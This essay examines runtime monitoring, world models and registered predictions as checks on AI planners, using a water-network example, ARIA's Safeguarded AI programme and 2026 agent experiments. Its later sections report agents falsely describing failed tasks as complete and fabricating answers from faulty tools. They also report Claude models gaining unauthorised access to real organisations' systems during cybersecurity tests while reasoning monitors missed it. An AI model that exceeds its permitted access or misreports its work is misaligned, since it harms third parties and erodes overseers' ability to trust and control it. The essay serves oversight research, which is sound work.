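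Tests of the design used simulated F-16 aircraft and neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, no two came closer than 1,602 feet, and the required distance was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Adding the decision module let them pass at 1,600 feet, which interfered less with their routes.

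With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500 feet, so the controllers used almost all the room that the check allowed. That was safe because the required distance was three times the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. But the simulation used the same aircraft model for its checks and its flights. When a planner pushes a real system to a limit calculated from a world model, the limit needs a margin for errors in that model.

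In the water plan, the rule would allow stage 4 if the crew could still return the network to a safe state after changing the valves. No later command can undo the demolition of the reservoir in stage 9, so the rule would permit it only if the model showed that the network could supply everyone indefinitely without the reservoir. The trial week with the reservoir's valves shut tests this claim before the demolition.

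ARIA's thesis gives the black-box simplex design as one way to build a safeguarded system. A revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), adds that the backup controller should meet the safety specification in a wider range of situations than the main controller, even if it performs less well. The backup often takes over when the model has just failed, so switching to it may not help if it depends on the same mistaken assumption.

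### Predictions from the planner and from a world model

An overseer with an audited world model has two forecasts to compare before a stage runs, the model's and the planner's.

Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance that the night flow after stage 4 will be between 40 and 60 litres per second, while the audited model gives that range a 15% chance and predicts about 65. The engineers can investigate why the two predictions differ before anyone adjusts a valve. The planner may be using information that the model leaves out, or it may have made a mistake.

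If nobody can find the reason and the stage is easy to reverse, running it will provide strong evidence. A flow in the planner's range would multiply the odds in favour of the planner's account over the world model's by 0.9 ÷ 0.15, or 6. In the earlier calculations, the ratio was only 1.8, and the overseer had to guess the rival's probability of 50%, whereas here the world model supplies the figure of 15%.

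A reading of 52 would match the planner's prediction but weaken the safety guarantee, because any safety proof for stages 5 to 10 would rely on a model that had just predicted badly. The engineers should correct the model and have the verifier check the remaining stages again, even though the planner was right.

| | Written by the planner | Computed from an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge behind it | Anything the planner knows, including things it cannot explain | Only what the model contains |
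| What a success supports | The planner's account and its competence | The model, and proofs that rely on it |
| Room for strategy | The planner can hedge or steer the result | Little, unless the planner helped to build the model |
| Quantities hidden from the planner | It cannot register forecasts for them | The overseer can compute them privately |
| What may go unchecked | Harms that the planner does not mention | Effects that the model leaves out |

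The overseer can use an audited model to privately calculate what 20 extra meters should read, then compare those predictions with the actual readings after the stage. But a model that covers only flow and pressure cannot predict dirty water, and a planner that knows about the dirt may not mention it. The planner's and overseer's predictions could then both come true without anyone measuring the harm.

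Agreement between the two forecasts is reassuring only if they would not make the same mistake. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. That rises to about 5.3% if half of each forecast's errors come from the same outdated map. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly multiply failure rates for a self-driving car with several kinds of sensor, which also requires the failures to be independent.

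Shared errors are a concern in the original ARIA design because it would adapt separate copies of one frontier AI model to write world models, search for proofs and control the system. A simple proof checker can catch a faulty proof whichever copy wrote it, but it cannot detect that the world model omits a pipe. People who know the network have to find such omissions, which is why the thesis requires human teams to audit the world models.

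Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, has proposed an independent predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the action could not go ahead if the estimate was too high. Because it would have no plan to protect, it would lack the planner's reason to hedge.

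In the approach Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the system would also learn a range of theories instead of relying on one, and weight each by how well the data support it. Suppose theories with a combined weight of 95% give the demolition a 0.1% chance of leaving the hospital short of water, while a theory with a weight of 5% gives it a 40% chance. A system that used only the best-supported theory would report 0.1%. Averaging over all of them gives about 2.1%, which is high enough to justify the trial week.

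Calculating these weights exactly would take far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The approximation should improve with more training, but the overseer couldn't tell from that how wrong it is today. A predictor without goals could also still make errors that correlate with the planner's. If it learned about the city from the same map as the planner, it would probably repeat the map's errors. Researchers have begun to test learned world models as checks on AI agents, though most of these models are much simpler than what Bengio proposes.

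### Broad bounds and narrow predictions

A world model used in a safety proof should never rule out something that later happens. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. For human behaviour, which is hard to predict, the model can list everything people might do without giving probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe in every case.

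A good stage prediction rules out as many outcomes as the planner honestly can. The safest model could rule out the fewest, which would make its predictions the least informative.

Stage 4 shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 60 of the district's 75 litres per second are leakage and 15 are ordinary night use. By the rule of thumb for pressure and leakage, the 30% pressure cut should leave 35 to 50 litres per second of leakage. A cautious model might allow for night use of 0 to 40, in case a fire crew is using the hydrants. The total could then be 35 to 90. A flow that stayed at 75 would fit this range, so a result inside it would not even show that the valve change had worked.

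The planner's range of 40 to 60 is much more informative, but it would be a poor basis for a safety proof because, by the planner's own estimate, the range will be wrong one time in ten. If a proof needed ten such ranges to hold, the formula with an ε of 0.1 would guarantee safety with a probability of only 35%.

The overseer can use the broad range for the safety proof and the narrow range to test whether the plan is working as described.

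| Night flow | Planner's prediction, 40 to 60 | Safety bound, 35 to 90 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Holds | Holds | Stage 5 can begin if the other checks pass |
| 68 | Fails | Holds | Stage 5 waits while engineers look for the cause |
| 30 | Fails | Fails | The proof no longer applies, and the crew moves to the backup settings at once |

If the reading is 68, the model still indicates that customers have enough pressure, so the engineers don't need to hurry. If the reading is 30, no combination of leakage and demand in the model explains it. A closed valve may have cut off several streets, and the overseer can no longer rely on anything the verifier proved about the district.

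Misses on the narrow prediction can also give engineers an early warning that the broad one may fail. If the planner predicts a flow of 40 to 60 after each of three similar stages and the actual flows are 64, 73 and 82, all three satisfy the safety bound but miss the narrow prediction by a growing amount. The engineers then have reason to re-examine the model before a reading passes 90.

The planner's range and the safety model's range need separate scoring. The interval score penalises the planner for a wide range. If the overseer penalised the safety model in the same way, the people or systems that maintain it would have a reason to leave out unlikely events. The safety model should lose credit when the outcome falls outside its range, and a wide range is a problem only if it prevents a useful proof.

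### An objection to the word "guarantee"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe paper was drafted but is not one of its authors. In early 2025, he called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He also thought it absurd to claim that researchers could build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. In his view, advocates base their case for the approach's feasibility on simple, closed settings, but their case for its importance on urgent risks from general AI.

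Hatfield-Dodds was responding to a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors. Ammann had argued that the guarantees concern a model, which never matches the world perfectly, and that a monitor adds protection when the two differ. The model also doesn't have to be exact. It can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Ammann added that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can examine them.

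One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to win some of its matches against people. Nobody had proved how large the error from this shortcut could be, but a monitor could still detect when the ball stopped behaving as the simulation predicted and switch to a backup.

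Ammann has the better argument on monitoring. The proof shows that the plan is safe if the model is right, and a monitor helps check whether the model is right. The proof also makes the monitor more useful by identifying the assumptions that matter. Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the name, since few people would expect a "guarantee" to include an unmeasured ε.

His doubt about useful sound models is harder to answer. If the pressure at the highest customer could fall below 15 metres when night use reached 40 litres per second, the verifier could not approve stage 4. The city could cancel the stage, or the engineers could assume that night use never exceeds 30 litres per second and get their proof. A large fire, which would break that assumption, then becomes part of ε, and the guarantee covers less than it seems to.

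How often this happens depends on the subject. Ammann accepted that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommended it for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. It probably happens relatively rarely in a water network, though a burst, a fire or an unrecorded pipe can still create conditions the model does not cover.

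### How ARIA's programme changed

The first ARIA thesis, from early 2024, proposed a programme to show that powerful AI could be useful while acting only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs, in the hope of encouraging international agreement to use AI this way. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for models and proofs, another would adapt frontier AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results in industry.

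Dalrymple had already loosened the standard of proof in the revised thesis of 2024. The machine-learning part now included estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computation, as long as adversarial training was used to produce them. Such an estimate could still be wrong when somebody has to act on it, so monitoring would matter even more.

ARIA made the larger change in November 2025, when it stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team would have developed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA decided to expand the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet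 between critical systems, such as power grids and water systems.

Ammann, who had become the programme's director, sets out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026. She reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. She says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Control of physical systems remains a later goal, and possible applications include water and wastewater operations.

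Runtime monitoring has two roles in the 2026 thesis. First, it is one of several tools to help people supervise AI-produced work. It would check whether observations fit the mathematical model and flag anomalies that might affect safety. Ammann calls this "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection in case others fail. Second, it is part of possible automated systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The verifier would certify the three together, so the proof would have to cover the switch to the backup as well as normal operation. The monitoring tool takes its expected values from the mathematical model, so registered forecasts from the planner would be an additional check.

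## What experiments with AI agents show

Most AI agents today work on web pages, in computer terminals and with company databases, where nobody has a proven mathematical model of what an action will do, so the expected result has to come from a language model or some other learned predictor. In experiments published in 2026, such predictions were right often enough to expose faults that other checks missed. But most of the predictions covered only the next step, and few of the studies report how often a mismatch between prediction and result was a false alarm.

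### How far ahead an agent can predict

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measures how well a language model predicts the results of its own commands on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers checked each explicit prediction in the model's reasoning against what happened next. The model was right 69.9% of the time before extra training in predicting its environment and 78.3% after.

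A hit rate of 78.3% is usable if the agent claims no more than 78.3% confidence. Against a rival that gives each result a 50% chance, a prediction made with that confidence carries about 0.25 bits of evidence, less than half as much as a 90% prediction. The hit rate may also overstate the model's accuracy, because it covers only the turns in which the model chose to predict. An agent required to predict every step would also have to predict the ones it was unsure about.

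Errors build up over several steps. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests language models as simulators of Diplomacy, a board game in which players give their orders simultaneously. An agent made plans inside the simulator, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the simulator was not given the other players' orders, the plans looked more successful in it than they were in the real engine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, so the plan a planner ranks highest may also have the least reliable forecasts.

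An agent can also be wrong about its starting state. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines systems in which one copy of a model plans and another acts. When both copies worked from screenshots, they disagreed about the current state in 26.5% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving them a text description of the screen cut these rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. The disagreements were common even when the acting copy followed the plan perfectly. The overseer therefore has good reason to check a stage's starting conditions independently.

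In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a plan an agent should commit to before looking again. In one simulation, the agent had to reach a coin in a named room without knowing how the nine rooms connected. In the other, it had to move household objects between five rooms. Cautious agents planned only as far as observed facts allowed, such as into the next unexplored room. Bold agents filled every gap with an assumption, planned all the way to the goal, and revised the plan only when the simulator rejected an action.

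The bold and cautious agents solved a similar share of the problems, but the bold ones usually had many more failed attempts. When the bold agents had no information about the layout, they made only slightly fewer calls to the language model than the cautious agents. When they had accurate statistics, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time, they made about 40% fewer calls.

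In the household setting, the result was different for agents that wrote a formal description of the problem for a classical planning program to solve, instead of choosing the actions themselves. Among these agents, the bold ones had fewer failures.

In the coin problems, bold agents that wrote formal descriptions treated the statistics almost as facts. But if a route depends on five connections, each with an independent 86% chance of existing, the whole route has only a 47% chance of existing. Huang and colleagues supplied only accurate statistics, so they did not measure what happens when the statistics are wrong. Failures also did little harm, since a rejected action left the simulated world unchanged.

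The experiment suggests that an agent can usefully commit about as far ahead as it has reliable information. If a forecast for stage 8 of the water plan depends on pipes nobody has inspected, it is mostly an assumption. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that began boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures. When the language model chose the actions itself, switching to caution in this way reduced failed attempts and took nearly as few calls as the bold approach. An overseer could similarly require shorter stages after a prediction fails.

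New observations help only if the agent draws the right conclusion from them. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe agents that become sure of the wrong explanation after one informative observation. To prevent this, they use a separate program that updates the probability of every possible state and shows the language model only those probabilities. This improved results on two small problems, but the program needs a complete list of possible states, and no city has such a list for its pipes.

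The planner's own doubts during a stage are also a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%. It fell further on attempts that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on attempts that failed (38).

### Faults that raise no error

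Many agent failures look like successes unless somebody knows what the result should have been. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies agents that handle airline bookings. An agent may cancel a reservation that it must not cancel under the airline's policy, and the booking software accepts the command because its format is valid. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

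The agent's own report may not reveal the problem either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents described 3% of their failed tasks as complete in one set of customer-service tasks and 45% to 48% in others. Language models that judged the records afterwards were poor at spotting these cases. Simple classifiers based on word counts did better, but for high-stakes work the paper recommends checking the agent's account directly against the state of the system.

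Agents also accept bad data from their tools. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently making up an answer. These failures began when the agent first read the faulty data and didn't notice anything wrong. If the agent had to state a prediction before running the tool, it or its overseer could check the data against that prediction as soon as the data arrived.

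### The same screen after two different actions

A login screen is normal after somebody taps "Sign in". After a tap on "View order", the same screen may be an attempt to steal a password. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, built a world model that detects this by predicting what each action should lead to. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder converts the current screenshot into 512 lists of numbers, one for each patch of the screen.
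2. A predictor takes these lists and the action, including where the finger touches, and computes the encoding it expects for the next screen.
3. After the action, the encoder converts the real next screen in the same way.
4. The system calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two encodings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect prediction has a surprise of 0.

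The predictor learned from about 1.85 million real transitions in phone apps and web pages, without any labels or examples of attacks. Most of a screen stays the same after a tap, so training gave eight times as much weight to the patches that changed.

The researchers made each attack in the test by taking a real screen and action and replacing the outcome with a login screen from an unrelated recording. The same login screen also appears in the test as the legitimate outcome of a different action. The test has 222 such pairs.

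The main measure is AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen legitimate case, with ties counting as half. Each of the 222 attacks is paired with a legitimate case whose final screen is identical pixel for pixel. A detector that sees only the final screen must give both cases the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 however well it recognises suspicious screens.

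In the water plan, too, the same reading can be good or bad depending on the stage it follows. A night flow of 52 litres per second is good news after the valve change in stage 4, but a fall from 75 to 52 after a stage that only replaced some meters would be a reason to stop.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Any check of the final screen alone | 0.5 |
| Trained classifier that sees both screens and the action, but no prediction | 0.833 |
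| gWorld-8B, which draws the next screen for another model to compare | 0.885 |
| People, on a sample of 40 cases | 0.958 |
| The encoded prediction | 0.987 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, shown both screens and the action | 0.995 |

The encoded prediction ranked 219 of the 222 pairs correctly and took 17 milliseconds per decision. gWorld-8B needed almost two minutes to draw a screen, not counting the time the other model took to compare it with the real one. Gemini's slightly higher score could be due to chance, but it shows that a strong general model can do this job without a specialised predictor. The small model's advantage is that it is fast enough to check every step. The comparison with the trained classifier also suggests that an explicit expectation helps, since the classifier had the same two screens and the action.

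A surprise may be harmless, such as a pop-up notification. The size of the surprise did not help distinguish harmful surprises from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.513. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small component on labelled examples to classify surprises by how the real encoding differed from the predicted one, and its AUC was 0.953. Recognising a login screen would have helped on that test, because the harmful surprises all ended on login screens and the harmless ones on harmless screens. But the component also scored 0.930 on the original 222 pairs, where recognising a login screen would not have helped.

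AUC does not give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, which an overseer would need to know. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt 63% of sound 100-step tasks. The attacks were also artificial. A login screen from an unrelated recording may look out of place, while a real attacker would try to imitate the app in use. Zhang and colleagues have not measured how hard it would be to forge a screen that fits the prediction.

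The predictor is separate from the planner and forecasts what an interface normally does after one action, so it resembles an overseer's independent world model more than a planner's stage prediction. When it built on its own forecasts for ten steps, their similarity to the real screen was 0.562, compared with 0.455 for assuming that nothing had changed. The experiment shows that, at least for predictions one step ahead, comparing an expectation with an observation can catch a fault that the observation alone cannot reveal.

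### Agents that commit to an expected result

In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the agent states what should be true after its next action, for example that it has calculated an athlete's average pace. It then acts, and a separate call to the language model checks the result against the statement. If the check fails, the agent tries another action, and after repeated failures it makes a new plan.

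On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, this agent scored 59.2. The best earlier method that needed no extra training scored 47.9 with the same language model, GPT-4. On long tasks, the agent scored 50.4 and the earlier method scored 34.8. With a check that always passed, the agent's overall score fell to 15.7, though the researchers got that figure by rescaling results with a factor taken from the recorded runs.

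The paper gives no false-alarm rate. In web research tasks, about 40% of the steps that eventually passed had failed the check at least once, and some of those failures may have been the checker's mistakes. The checker also missed some errors. When it accepted that the agent had reached its goal, the final answer was correct only 79% of the time on one set of questions that require linking several facts, and 60% of the time on another.

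The check also changed how the agents behaved. When it required complete results, they tended to fill the gaps with plausible values they had not found. It worked better for agents to pass on partial findings, marked as uncertain. This is another reason not to require a planner to state more confidence than it has.

Because the agent can keep trying until the check passes, these statements are closer to intentions than to forecasts.

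*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of failed predictions. Its system predicts the outcome of an action before taking it. If the prediction is wrong, the system proposes explanations and may run an experiment to choose between them. It fixes in advance which results would support or contradict an explanation, and counts a test as inconclusive if the required conditions did not hold. An explanation can guide later actions only after independent tests in different episodes have supported it, and the failed prediction that prompted it does not count as support.

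In one household task, an agent without learned rules was standing across the kitchen from the fridge when it predicted that using the fridge would cool a mug. Nothing happened, and the agent kept failing until it reached the limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief, which had already learned from cooling bread and lettuce that the agent must stand at the open fridge, finished the task in ten decisions.

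The main baseline uses the same predictor but cannot apply learned rules. Across 134 household tasks, EvoBelief raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. In another test, the key that opened a door changed without warning halfway through. In one version of this test, EvoBelief succeeded in 78.3% of episodes before the change and 81.7% after it, while the baseline almost never succeeded. With its experiments removed, EvoBelief did no better than the baseline.

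Wang and colleagues do not report how often a failed prediction led to an investigation when nothing was wrong. Their environments have little random noise, so one failed prediction is much stronger evidence of a problem than it would be in a water network. The researchers note that noisier settings would need statistical tests, and that costly or irreversible experiments would need explicit risk limits or human approval.

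A related study, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), does give a false-alarm rate, though the agent does not supply the expected values. Its system tests tool results for consistency and shows the outcome to a language model acting as judge. The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by about 5.9. If one run in 20 has a fault, about three flags in four are false alarms, and an overseer would want a quick second check before stopping the work. The system re-checks a failed result once.

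None of these experiments tests a planner with an incentive to mislead its overseer. Zhang and colleagues simulate a dishonest interface, but their predictor has no incentive to give a wrong forecast. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the agents need accurate information to finish their tasks. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which describes programs that check an agent's actions before the agent takes them, assumes "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one". The results are therefore evidence about honest mistakes. A direct test of deliberate deception would reward a planner for completing a harmful plan, let it write its own predictions for each stage, and measure how often the overseer stopped it.

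### The cybersecurity-test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic first suggested that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this view despite considerable evidence against it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual outputs from the run without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from a real system.

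An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record, in most of those runs it carried on.

Suppose the testers had required the agent to predict, before each stage, that no computer outside the exercise would answer a request. The testers would keep the network log themselves and halt the run if it showed a single outside answer. If the log has a 0.1% chance of showing such an answer when the connection is closed and a 95% chance when it is open, seeing one multiplies the odds of an open connection by 950. Testers who had put the chance of an open connection at 1 in 1,000 would now put it at about 50%, which is more than enough reason to stop and investigate.

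When Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it was acting on a real system, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. If that was correct, the step's success would be equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it could not help show whether the system was real.

A prediction fixed in advance would also have limited how far the research model could reinterpret its evidence. No result could have ruled out a perfect replica of the internet, because it would look the same as the real one. The prediction that no outside system would respond is easier to test. A response would have given the testers a reason to halt the run, however the model explained it.

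Anthropic could not have left the decision to halt to the model. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still behaved in much the same way until the evidence was unambiguous. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would also have missed this incident, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A rule based on the network log would not depend on the model's reasoning.

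The testers could also have treated "no internet access" as a starting condition and checked it before the run. That would probably have exposed the mistake without any prediction from the model. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A registered prediction would be a second safeguard in case the first check missed something or the connection opened later.

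The log would have done less to prevent the error Claude Opus 4.7 made. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The log would have revealed the unexpected connection. But in a test that allowed internet access, the model could have correctly predicted that the company's systems would respond and still have had no permission to use them. To prevent that, testers have to list the systems the model may use, which none of the four prompts did.
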